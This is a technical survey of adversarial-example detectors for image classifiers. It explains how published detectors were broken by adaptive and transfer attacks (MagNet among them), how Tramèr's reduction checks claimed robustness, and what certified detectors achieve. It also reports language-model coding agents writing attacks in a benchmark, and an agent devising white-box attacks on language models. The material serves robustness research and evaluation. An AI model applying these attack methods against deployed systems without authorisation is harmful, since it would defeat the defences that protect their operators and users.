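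### Eleven failures out of thirteen

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the tests to thirteen published defences that stronger attacks had already broken or later broke. For eleven, the attack in the original paper failed the test. The eleven included all three detectors in the study: the noise test by Roth and colleagues, the trapdoor detector, and an image detector that Yang and colleagues published in 2020 (unrelated to the speech detector).

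Nobody had independently re-evaluated Yang's image detector before Zimmermann's team did. The original attack ignored the detector and scored 0.26 in the regular test and 0.63 in the inverted one. The team replaced it with a PGD attack that combined the classifier's loss with feature matching. The new attack scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from the published 99% to below 12%.

The test also exposed a programming error in the evaluation of a classifier by Sarkar and colleagues. The original attack found the planted example for only about 20 of 512 images (4%). The network uses batch normalisation, which rescales its inner values using statistics from a batch of images. The evaluation code let these statistics change during the attack, so the network's behaviour changed while the attack was running. After Zimmermann's team held the statistics constant and increased the number of PGD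 steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example, and the classifier's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to about 1%. The team made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much the extra steps contributed.

### What a pass leaves open

Two flawed evaluations of classifiers passed the test. In the evaluation of EMPIR, the attack tried to change the classifier's predicted label instead of moving away from the correct label. If the classifier had already mislabelled an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test couldn't reveal this, because its new classifier always labels the original image correctly. The other evaluation passed because the test was too easy. Random search succeeded on more than 75% of images, and Zimmermann's team couldn't lower that rate.

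Passing the test also gives no evidence about the original last layer, which the test removes. If a defence hides its gradients there, the attack may pass the test and still fail on the real system. Defences that classify an image by comparing it with its nearest neighbours need a modified test, and a test may be hard or impossible to build for some defences that use generative models.

Evaluators have some freedom in setting the test's difficulty. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, then comparing the attack with random search. Evaluators who want their attack to pass could make the test too easy, so they should report random search's success rate next to the score.

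An attack can also fail the test and still break the real defence, because the planted region can be harder to find than the adversarial examples in the original system. This happened with four of the improved attacks in the study, including the one by Bryniarski and colleagues on the trapdoor detector. A low score therefore casts doubt on an attack only when the attack has failed to break the defence.

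### AutoAttack and the limits of a fixed collection

Many evaluators would prefer a standard tool that runs strong attacks without tuning. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is the best-known such tool for classifiers. It runs a fixed set of attacks whose parameters are set automatically. Some of these attacks use gradients and others don't.

Combining several attacks helps because each has its own weaknesses. On a classifier by Mustafa and colleagues, the original PGD attack left 32.32% robust accuracy. Two components of AutoAttack reduced this further, AutoPGD to 8.16% and FAB to 0.71%. When Zimmermann's team made their test harder, the scores of PGD and AutoPGD fell, while FAB's stayed at 1.

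AutoAttack can't be applied directly to a detector, because its losses depend only on the classifier's output. Running it on the classifier alone amounts to an oblivious attack. An evaluator could combine the classifier and detector into one network, as Carlini and Wagner did with their function $G$, but would still have to design a suitable combination. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt for the dropout detector worked poorly.

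In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Their main reason was that no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences they studied. They also found that designers often reused an earlier adaptive attack without changing it for the new defence. These findings are a strong argument against relying on a fixed list of attacks, but software that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack for it wouldn't be limited to such a list. Many successful attacks are also fairly simple. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), variants of known, simple attacks regularly break defences from leading conferences.

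### Language-model agents as attackers

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could do this work. Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, had been among the researchers who said in 2020 that it couldn't be automated. The benchmark tests agents, which are language models that can run code and edit files. Each agent is given the source code of a defence, a working version of it, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered copies of the images that fool the defence. The agent may also read the paper that introduced the defence, but this didn't help in early experiments.

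The team started with 612,495 preprints and narrowed them down to 211 sufficiently different defences with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, even after a few hours of work on each project, often because it relied on outdated software. This left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The team added 24 more from a course on evaluating robustness, where published defences had been rewritten to make them easy to analyse.

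An agent breaks a defence if it reduces accuracy to less than half of its original value. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the team built an agent that works in four stages:

1. Write a function that takes an image and returns the class probabilities.
2. Make this function differentiable.
3. Attack it with one step along the gradient.
4. Extend the attack to many steps, as in PGD.

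The agent, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 research implementations, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. Most failures at the second stage involved an operation with no obvious differentiable substitute. In one case, the agent replaced the gradient of such an operation with the sum of the input pixels, which is useless for an attack. When a defence obfuscated its gradients, the agent could take steps along them but never worked out how to fix the problem.

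Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported results for a newer model four months later, in the conference version. The table combines both sets of results.

| Model in the agent | Course implementations broken | Research implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

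Success on the course code doesn't reliably predict success on research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost as well as Opus 4 on the course code but less than half as well on the research code. Some of the difficulty of research code has little to do with robustness. In the earlier tests, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

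Other features of the benchmark could make the agents look better than they are. Some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models may have seen in training, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper didn't improve its results much. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks without gradients can defeat many defences, so an agent can succeed without solving the gradient problem. Some implementations are simplified, and the team warn against treating a success as a definitive break of the original defence.

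The benchmark mostly covers classifiers. Its creators don't say how many of the defences are detectors, but about nine of the 46 papers propose ways to detect or reject inputs. In the earlier results, the agents broke MagNet and BAARD, which both include a detector, but made no progress on the trapdoor detector. They lowered accuracy only from 49.1% to 36.4% against *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, whose detector tests both noise and distance to the boundary.

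People had already defeated both of those detectors with attacks designed for them. The agent's four stages don't include designing an objective that covers both the classifier and the detector, which may be why it did badly. The implementations may also differ from the ones that people attacked, since the trapdoor system's accuracy was only 37.7% before any attack. Even the two successes need checking, because a function that returns class probabilities can omit the decision to reject an image.

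The claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated is no longer strictly true, since agents have written working attacks on some research code. But experts designed the four stages, and even the strongest ensemble failed on 63% of the research implementations. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do considerably better. In the earlier tests, the attempts cost between \$0.51 and \$3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so an evaluator can reasonably add an agent's attack to the others and keep the best result for each image.

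More recently, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (*Claudini*, 2026) automated the design of attack algorithms by having a coding agent develop white-box attacks on language models. These attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agent started from existing attack code and had a clear metric to improve. To do the same for an image detector, an evaluator would first have to supply a consistent loss for the classifier and detector together, or have the agent find one.

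## Comparing the claim with what theory allows

A critic can question a detector's claim without running an attack, by checking what the claim implies. In 2022, Tramèr proved that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust at ε/2 and never rejects an input. That classifier might take impractically long to run, but the critic can still compare its implied accuracy with that of real classifiers, which researchers have tested more consistently than detectors.

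### Building a classifier from a detector

As before, let $f$ be the classifier and detector combined, with $\bot$ for a rejection. The new classifier $g$ labels an input $z$ in three steps:

1. Run $f$ on $z$. If $f$ accepts it, return the label.
2. Otherwise, search all inputs within ε/2 of $z$ for any that $f$ accepts, and return that input's label.
3. If there is none, return a random label.

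Suppose $f$ is robust on an image $x$ with correct label $y$. This means that $f$ accepts $x$ and labels it correctly, and that it returns either $y$ or $\bot$ for every input within ε of $x$. An attacker now changes $x$ into $z$, at a distance of at most ε/2. The proof that $g$ still returns $y$ is short:

- The search always finds something, because $x$ itself is within ε/2 of $z$ and $f$ accepts it.
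- Any accepted input $x'$ that the search finds is within ε of $x$, because $d(x,x') \le d(x,z) + d(z,x') \le \varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$.
- At that distance, $f$ can only return $y$ or $\bot$. Since it accepted $x'$, it must have returned $y$.

So $g$ is robust at ε/2 on every image where $f$ is robust at ε, and its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as $f$'s at ε.

A one-pixel image shows why the budget is halved. Suppose the pixel's value is 100 and ε is 8, so $f$ returns the correct label or a rejection for every value from 92 to 108. If an attacker changes the value to 104 and $f$ rejects it, $g$ searches from 100 to 108, where every value that $f$ accepts gets the correct label. If the attacker changes it to 106 and $f$ rejects it, $g$ searches from 102 to 110, and $f$ may accept 109 and give it the wrong label.

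Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one.

The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality used in the second step, including L-infinity and L2. It doesn't cover adversarial patches, where the attacker may change one small area of the image as much as they like, because two small patches in opposite corners don't fit inside one patch of twice the size.

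Most of the computation in $g$ goes into the search. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a budget of 4/255 allows nine levels for most of them, so there are up to $9^{3072}$ images to search, or about $10^{2931}$. With a faster search, $g$ would still return the correct label whenever it found an accepted input, but it might fail to find one that exists.

### Errors on unaltered images

Classification errors and false positives lower robust accuracy with rejection, so they also lower the accuracy that the reduction implies. If a detector's published error rates imply a robust accuracy with rejection of at least 85%, then $g$ has a robust accuracy of at least 85% at half the distance. The area under the ROC curve alone isn't enough to calculate such a bound.

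On unaltered images, $g$ is at least as accurate as $f$, because it copies every label that $f$ gives and may also correctly label some images that $f$ rejects.

### Building a detector from a classifier

The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, one can build a detector that is robust at ε with the same robust accuracy. The detector searches within ε/2 of its input for a point that the classifier labels differently. It rejects the input if it finds one and accepts it otherwise.

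To see why this works, suppose the classifier is robust at ε/2 on an image $x$, and an attacker finds a mislabelled $z$ within ε of $x$ that the detector accepts. The point halfway between $x$ and $z$ is within ε/2 of both. The detector accepted $z$, so the halfway point must have the same wrong label as $z$. But the classifier is robust on $x$, so that point must also have the correct label. These can't both be true, so no such $z$ exists.

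Building a detector from a classifier in this way lowers accuracy on unaltered images, because the detector rejects every image that is too close to a decision boundary. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of unaltered images and has a robust accuracy of 79% at 4/255. The resulting detector has a robust accuracy of 79% at 8/255, but it accepts and correctly labels only 79% of unaltered images.

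A certified classifier comes with a method for proving that its label stays the same within some distance of an input. This proof can replace the search, and the system rejects any input for which the proof fails. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) used this idea to guarantee that the system detects every adversarial example within the budget, though it also flags some ordinary images.

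### Checking a claim of 90%

Suppose a paper claims a robust accuracy with rejection of 90% on CIFAR-10, for L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. By the reduction, this implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best such classifier that Tramèr knew of, published by Rebuffi and colleagues in 2021, reached about 79% without extra training data. The implied classifier would make less than half as many errors (10% instead of 21%).

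Newer classifiers may do better than 79%, but most papers report results only for 8/255, as *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) points out. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 62.12% for 4/255, but it uses a form of adversarial training that saves computation by using one-step attacks, so this figure is weak evidence about the best possible result.

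The classifier in the comparison should have the same training data as the detector, because extra data can make classifiers more robust. Comparing the detector with classifiers at 8/255 would also be unfair, since a rejection option can make a system robust to larger changes. The invented claim of 70% at 8/255 from earlier in this reference passes the check, because 70% is below 79%.

### Fourteen published detectors

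Tramèr applied the reduction to 14 detectors and concluded that 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the state of the art. The table shows the results for detectors described in earlier sections. Most of the claimed accuracies are lower bounds that he calculated from published error rates.

| Detector | Data | Budget ε | Claimed robust accuracy with rejection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
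|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (LID) | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
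| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L-infinity, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | L-infinity, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

"Far more robust" is too strong for some of the 12 detectors. Yu and colleagues' detector exceeds the best classifier by only two percentage points, and Feinman and colleagues' detector by seven. The gaps of 20 points or more are much harder to dismiss.

Most of the original papers tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr treated their results as claims about every attack within the budget. Authors who claim only to detect certain attacks could object that the reduction doesn't apply to them, but then their detectors offer no protection against an attacker who chooses a different attack.

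The check can also miss false claims. The 66% for the noise test by Roth and colleagues was well below the 79% for classifiers, yet an adaptive attack later reduced the test's detection rate to zero. The 55% measured at 8/255 for the generative system from Yin's team also looked plausible until a better attack lowered it.

### Why an implausible claim may still be true

The reduction doesn't refute an implausible claim about a detector, because nobody can run the implied classifier. The claim could still be true if unlimited computing time at test time would make classifiers much more robust than current ones, so refuting it takes working adversarial examples.

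Tramèr doubts that limited computing time is what keeps classifiers from being robust. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty is making classifiers robust on new images. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for one artificial task, a more robust classifier needs more training data regardless of computing power. The reduction adds no training data, since $g$ uses the detector exactly as its designers trained it.

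Some artificial tasks are exceptions. Researchers have used cryptography to construct tasks for which robust classifiers exist but no efficient method can learn them. Tramèr considers these tasks unlike natural images, because people recognise slightly altered photographs quickly and reliably. This shows that an efficient solution exists, though people have also seen far more than the images in CIFAR-10.

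He compares this to a warning sign that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described for supposed mathematical breakthroughs, where the method seems to prove something much stronger that the authors never discuss. None of the papers on the 12 detectors claimed a breakthrough in robust classification. Many of these detectors also rely on simple statistical tests, and simple methods have a poor record in robust classification.

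The reduction also extends some limits on classifiers to detectors. For certain tasks, Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with high accuracy on unaltered inputs must have low robust accuracy at some distance ε. A system with a detector therefore faces the same trade-off at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper gives the distance as ε/2, but his theorem implies 2ε.) *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proved directly that systems with a rejection option trade accuracy on unaltered inputs against robustness, whichever algorithm decides what to reject.

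### How a rejection class enters a proof

A certified detector comes with a proof that covers every change to the input within the budget, so its robustness figures don't depend on how strong an attack is. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter built one in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* (2021) by adding a rejection class to a certified classifier.

They used interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values that each unit in a network can take. With an L-infinity budget, each pixel starts with the range from $x_i - \varepsilon$ to $x_i + \varepsilon$. If a unit has weights $w_i$ and bias $b$, and its inputs have ranges with midpoints $m_i$ and half-widths $r_i$, its value lies within

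$$\sum_i w_i m_i + b \;\pm\; \sum_i |w_i|\, r_i.$$

For example, if two pixels each have a value between 0.4 and 0.6, a unit that subtracts one from the other has a value between −0.2 and 0.2. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives bounds on the logits.

The ranges can be much wider than necessary, because the method doesn't track how units are related. If a later layer subtracted the unit's value from a copy of it, the result would always be 0, but the calculated range would be −0.4 to 0.4. A proof can therefore fail even when no adversarial example exists.

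An ordinary classifier is certifiably robust on an image if the correct class's logit $Z_y$ is at least as high as every wrong class's logit $Z_k$ for all allowed changes. With a rejection class $a$, the correct class no longer has to win everywhere. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, write the condition for each wrong class $k$ as

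$$\min_{d(x,x') \le \varepsilon} \max\big(Z(x')_y - Z(x')_k,\; Z(x')_a - Z(x')_k\big) \ge 0.$$

At every point within the budget, either the correct class or the rejection class must do at least as well as class $k$.

Suppose the logits depend on a single inner value $s$ between 0 and 1, with $Z_y = 5 - 4s$, $Z_a = 4s$ and $Z_k = 2$. The correct class has a logit of only 1 at $s = 1$, and the rejection class has a logit of 0 at $s = 0$, so neither beats class $k$ for every $s$. Separate bounds on the two logits don't help, because they allow both logits to be at their lowest at once.

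The proof instead uses a weighted average of the two logits. With equal weights, the average is always 2.5. The higher logit is never below the average, so at least one of the two classes always has a higher logit than class $k$. To find the proof, a program called a verifier searches for weights that make this argument work.

To make such proofs possible, Sheikholeslami's team trained the network on a sum of three losses. The first is the cross-entropy on unaltered images. The second is the worst-case cross-entropy when the network has to give the correct label. The third is the worst-case loss when it may give either the correct label or a rejection, whichever has the lower loss. They replaced both worst-case losses with upper bounds from interval calculations, so the training didn't depend on an attack finding the worst input.

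### Certified accuracy and its cost

On CIFAR-10, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, Sheikholeslami and colleagues proved an error of at most 63.63%, a certified accuracy of about 36%. To get this guarantee, they accepted a 55.6% error on unaltered images, whereas an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier can have an error of about 5%. At 16/255, the certified error was 67.92% and the error on unaltered images was 66.37%.

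These results agree with the reduction. Tramèr compared them with a certified classifier that reached 39% accuracy at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, which is close to the detector's accuracy at twice the distance. But the comparison is less meaningful for certified systems, because with unlimited time one could in principle certify a robust classifier by checking every input within the allowed distance. An inefficient classifier with much higher certified accuracy therefore wouldn't be surprising.

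Baharlouei and colleagues improved the detector by adding more rejection classes. A single class with a linear score can only cut off one side of the data. In their example, ordinary inputs lie around 0 and adversarial inputs lie around −10 and 10. One rejection class catches only one of the adversarial groups and leaves an error of about 34%, while two classes catch both and reduce the error to below 10%.

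Adding rejection classes doesn't always help, because several may learn to catch the same inputs. One network did worse with ten rejection classes than with one until the researchers added a penalty for unused classes. They also used a more precise verifier, β-CROWN. When a unit could be either on or off, β-CROWN splits its range into those two cases and proves each separately.

The table converts the published CIFAR-10 errors to accuracies. IBP stands for interval bound propagation, and IBP-CROWN adds tighter linear bounds during training.

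| System | Unaltered images, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Unaltered images, 16/255 | Certified, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, IBP | 49.49% | 31.56% | 31.03% | 21.88% |
| Classifier, IBP-CROWN | 45.98% | 33.06% | 33.94% | 23.20% |
| One rejection class | 44.40% | 36.37% | 33.63% | 32.08% |
| Several rejection classes, IBP | 43.28% | 38.55% | 33.75% | 35.43% |
| Several rejection classes, β-CROWN | 43.28% | 42.45% | 33.75% | 37.19% |

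A single rejection class raises certified accuracy over IBP-CROWN by almost nine percentage points at the larger budget and by about three at 8/255. The highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in this comparison is 42.45%.

The last two figures for 16/255 are higher than the accuracy on unaltered images. Robust accuracy with rejection cannot exceed that accuracy, because it requires the system to accept and correctly label the original. Under Baharlouei and colleagues' condition, an image can count as certified even if the network rejects the original. Under the stricter definition, the accuracy at 16/255 is at most 33.75%, and some of the gain at 8/255 may also come from the looser condition.

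There is another discrepancy at 8/255. A network's certified accuracy can't exceed its accuracy under attack, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes. But Baharlouei's team also reported that a network with several rejection classes had 39.71% accuracy under PGD, below the certified 42.45%. The two results list slightly different accuracies on unaltered images, so they may come from different networks, or the two tests may count rejected originals differently. The 42.45% figure needs confirmation before it can serve as a benchmark.

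All of these results come from experiments on small images. Baharlouei and colleagues used only MNIST and CIFAR-10 because training verifiable networks takes so much computation.

### Rejection by confidence and by margin

Randomised smoothing, another way to certify a system, runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. This gives a guarantee for L2 changes that holds with high probability. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) added a rule that rejects uncertain inputs. On CIFAR-10, this increased the size of the change needed to cause an accepted error by up to 20.93%. The gain is modest, since the reduction would allow rejection to increase that size by up to 100%.

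*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the margin, which is the highest output's lead over the second highest. The outputs of a network with Lipschitz constant $L$ change by at most $L$ times the distance the input moves, so an attack with an L2 budget of ε can change the difference between any two outputs by at most $B = \sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon$.

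Suppose a correctly labelled image has a margin of $q$. The wrong class starts at least $q$ behind, so its lead after an attack is at most $B - q$. Every adversarial example within the budget therefore has a margin of at most $B$, and a detector that rejects every input with a margin of at most $B$ catches them all. It also rejects every ordinary image with a margin that small.

A threshold of $B/2$ would reject fewer ordinary images and still protect every image that the detector accepts when unaltered. With $B = 1$, an image with a margin of 0.7 passes this lower threshold, and the detector rejects its adversarial copies because their margins are at most 0.3. An ordinary image with a margin of 0.2 could have an adversarial copy with a margin of 0.8, which the detector would accept at the lower threshold but reject at the higher one. Under robust accuracy with rejection, such images count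 as failures at either threshold because the detector rejects the originals.

Finding $L$ is difficult, although some networks are designed to have a known value. For one of these, Zhang and colleagues certified that every adversarial example within the budget would be detected. For standard networks, the provable values of $L$ are so large that the threshold is useless. The researchers therefore estimated $L$ around each input, which gives a valid certificate only if the estimate is high enough.

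With these estimates, the detectors rejected every adversarial example tested within the budget on VGG16, a standard CIFAR-10 network, and the certificate was valid for 62–82% of them. These results describe only the tested examples and aren't a guarantee for every possible change. An attacker could look for inputs where the estimate is too low.

High detection rates can also come with many false positives. At an L2 budget of 0.5, one of the detectors rejected 93.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Adversarially training the classifier reduced this to 32.2%, with a detection rate of at least 99%. On ImageNet, with a more recent network (ViT-B/16) and a much smaller budget of 0.1, the detection rate was 100% and the false-positive rate was only 3.6%.

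An earlier certified detector by Shumailov and colleagues had the opposite guarantee. Every input it flags is certain to be adversarial, but it misses some adversarial examples. This suits an operator who considers false alarms worse than missed attacks.

### Guarantees for arbitrary test inputs

All of these certificates depend on a perturbation budget. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved a guarantee without one for selective classification, where a system may decline to answer. The guarantee holds even if the attacker replaces test inputs with anything at all, but it requires the system to see the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to reject.

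It needs the batch because an attacker who finds a single mistake can repeat it, and a thousand near-copies of a misclassified image are suspicious even if the image itself looks normal.

The system first trains a classifier $h$ on $n$ labelled examples. The attacker sees $h$ and the training data, and changes any number of $n$ ordinary test examples. An algorithm called Rejectron then looks for a second classifier that agrees with $h$ on all the training examples but disagrees on many test inputs. It rejects every input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no such classifier disagrees with $h$ on more than a small share of the batch.

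The proof assumes that the true labelling rule is one of the classifiers Rejectron can choose. This rule agrees with $h$ on the training examples, because $h$ makes no errors there. If $h$ were still wrong on many accepted inputs, the true rule would disagree with it there, and Rejectron would have kept searching. Rejectron rejects few ordinary inputs because it never rejects a training example, and ordinary test examples come from the same source.

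With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the share of the batch that the system accepts and mislabels is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta},$$

and the share of the original test examples that it would reject has the same limit. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is: the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. With $d = 10$, $n = 100{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, both limits are about 6%.

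The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The true labelling rule belongs to a known family with a limited VC dimension, and it doesn't change between training and testing.
- The system can always find the classifier in that family with the fewest errors on a given set of examples.
- The system can wait for a large batch before it answers, or correct its answers afterwards.

These conditions are hard to meet with large neural networks. If $d$ were 1,000,000 and $n$ were 50,000, the formula would give a limit of over 2,500%, which guarantees nothing. Training a network also doesn't reliably find the classifier with the fewest errors. With noise, even the best classifier in the family may be wrong on a share $\eta$ of examples, and then no algorithm can in general guarantee errors and rejections much below $\sqrt{\eta}$. If $\eta$ is 1%, for example, errors and rejections can be on the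 order of 10%.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that the limit can't improve much even without noise, since for some families the errors and rejections together must be at least proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$. Their experiments were a proof of concept on handwritten letters. In one, they repeated the inputs that a classifier got wrong, as a spammer might resend a message that got through. In another, they added capital letters to the test set of a classifier trained only on lower-case ones. A simple version of the method that needs no training labels was highly accurate on the inputs it accepted, and rejected most of the adversarial inputs or capitals.

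## Testing against attackers who cannot see the detector

An online service can keep the weights of its classifier and detector secret, which stops attackers from computing gradients through them. Hiding the design is harder, because researchers publish their methods and many systems are trained on similar data. How much secrecy helps therefore depends on how much an attacker can achieve by building a substitute system or querying the service.

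### Attacking a copy of the detector

In a transfer attack, the attacker creates adversarial examples using a copy of the system, then submits them to the real one. The attacker has to allow for differences between the two. Suppose a detector rejects any input that scores above 0, and its scores differ from the copy's by up to 0.5. An adversarial example that scores −0.1 on the copy may score 0.4 on the real detector and be rejected, while one that scores −0.6 on the copy will pass both. Attackers therefore aim for a safety margin, which usually means changing the image more.

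Carlini and Wagner's 2017 survey included attacks in which the attacker cannot see the detector and trains a copy of it instead. They considered this test worthwhile only if an oblivious attack, which ignores the detector, fails and a white-box attack, which has full access to it, succeeds. If the oblivious attack already works, the attacker doesn't need a copy, and if the white-box attack fails, an attack with less information should fail too.

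For most of these tests, the researchers split the training images in half and trained one system on each half. They attacked the first system and checked whether the resulting adversarial images also fooled the second. The table shows the results on MNIST.

| Detector | What the attacker knew | Success rate | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | A copy of the whole system | 98% | 5.3, compared with 5.1 without the detector |
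| Inner-layer network (Metzen and colleagues) | The real classifier and a copy of the detector | 84% | Low-confidence examples |
| | | 98% | 28% more than for low-confidence examples |
| Dropout | A copy of the whole system | 90% | 3.68 |
| | | 98% | 4.23 (15% more) |

Secrecy made the extra-class detector harder to attack. A white-box attack needed a mean distance of 2.26, less than half the distance needed when the detector was hidden. But hiding an ordinary classifier with no detector gave nearly the same protection, so the detector itself added only 4%. The changes needed to fool the hidden detector are probably visible, since people began to notice changes at a distance of about 3.8 in the same survey.

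The result for the inner-layer network tests hiding a detector more directly, because the attacker knew the classifier. Hiding it stopped 16% of low-confidence examples but only 2% of high-confidence ones, which still looked like the originals. However, Metzen and colleagues designed their detector for CIFAR-10, and this test used MNIST.

Hiding the weights added little for dropout, because white-box examples already have to fool many random versions of the network.

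An attacker doesn't always need much data to train a copy of the detector. For the kernel density detector, Carlini and Wagner gave the defender 95% of the training images and the attacker the other 5%. The attack still succeeded, with no increase in the distance between the original and adversarial images.

### MagNet, a defence with secret autoencoders

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) proposed a defence that relied explicitly on secrecy. The defence uses autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input after passing it through a restricted internal representation. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary images should reproduce those well and other inputs badly.

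MagNet has two parts, a detector and a "reformer". The detector rejects an input $x$ if its reconstruction error,

$$E(x) = \|x - AE(x)\|_p,$$

is above a threshold. Here $AE(x)$ is the autoencoder's output, and $p$ is 1 or 2. If the detector accepts the input, the reformer passes it through an autoencoder and gives the result to the classifier. Meng and Chen expected the detector to catch large changes and the reformer to undo small ones.

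On CIFAR-10, they added a second kind of detector, which compares the class probabilities $P$ for the input with the probabilities $Q$ for its reconstruction. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q),$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A confident network makes this comparison difficult. If one of two classes leads by 20 logits for the original and by 10 for the reconstruction, its probability rounds to 1.000 both times. Meng and Chen therefore divided the logits by a "temperature" before the softmax. With a temperature of 10, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.73, so the difference becomes measurable.

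They set the thresholds using only ordinary images. On MNIST, each detector could reject at most 0.1% of the images in a validation set. On CIFAR-10, the limits were 0.5% for the detector based on reconstruction error and 1% for those based on probabilities.

Against the oblivious L2 version of the C&W attack, MagNet rejected or correctly labelled 99.5% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10. Without MagNet, the classifier got all of them wrong. Adding MagNet lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

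Meng and Chen didn't claim robustness to white-box attacks, and their own white-box attack always fooled the reformer. They proposed a "grey-box" setting in which the attacker knows everything except the weights of the autoencoders. The defender trains many autoencoders and picks one at random, so the choice acts like a cipher's secret key.

To test this on CIFAR-10, they trained eight autoencoders $AE_1, \dots, AE_8$ together and penalised them for resembling each other. Their loss was

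$$\sum_i \mathrm{MSE}\big(x, AE_i(x)\big) - \alpha \sum_i \mathrm{MSE}\big(AE_i(x), \overline{AE}(x)\big),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error, $\overline{AE}(x)$ is the average of the eight outputs, and α was 0.2. They then attacked one autoencoder at a time. Accuracy was about 0% if the defender used the same one and over 90% if the defender used another. With a random choice, accuracy was between 80% and 82%.

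That figure mostly reflects the attacker's chance of guessing the wrong autoencoder. The defender picks a different one seven times out of eight, and 7/8 of 92.5% is about 81%. Meng and Chen assumed that an attacker couldn't feasibly fool all the autoencoders at once, but their experiment did not test this. They also removed the detectors, because the standard C&W attack couldn't handle them, and used only low-confidence examples, which tend to transfer poorly.

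### How a transfer attack defeated MagNet

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked many autoencoders together. They trained 32 of their own, all different from the 16 that the defender used. They then looked for a change that would work on every copy, by minimising

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_j \ell_j(x') + d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\big).$$

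Here $\ell_j$ is the C&W loss after reformer $j$ has processed the image, and $D_j$ and $\tau_j$ are the score and threshold of detector $j$. The attack searched for suitable weights $c$ and $d$ at the same time.

The attackers built in two safety margins. Their copies of the detector rejected 1% of ordinary images, while the real one rejected only 0.1%, so an example that passed the copies would probably pass the real detector too. They also set the confidence κ to 1 instead of 0.

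The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images, with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target. MagNet raised the mean L2 distance from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner did not tune the number of autoencoders or the confidence, so smaller changes might have been enough. They used the published code for MNIST but had to write the CIFAR-10 version from the description in the MagNet paper.

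The comparison with cipher keys fails because finding one key normally doesn't help an attacker find another. Autoencoders trained on the same images are similar, so an example that fools 32 of them will probably fool the next. Adding more autoencoders to the defender's collection prevents this only if they fail on different inputs.

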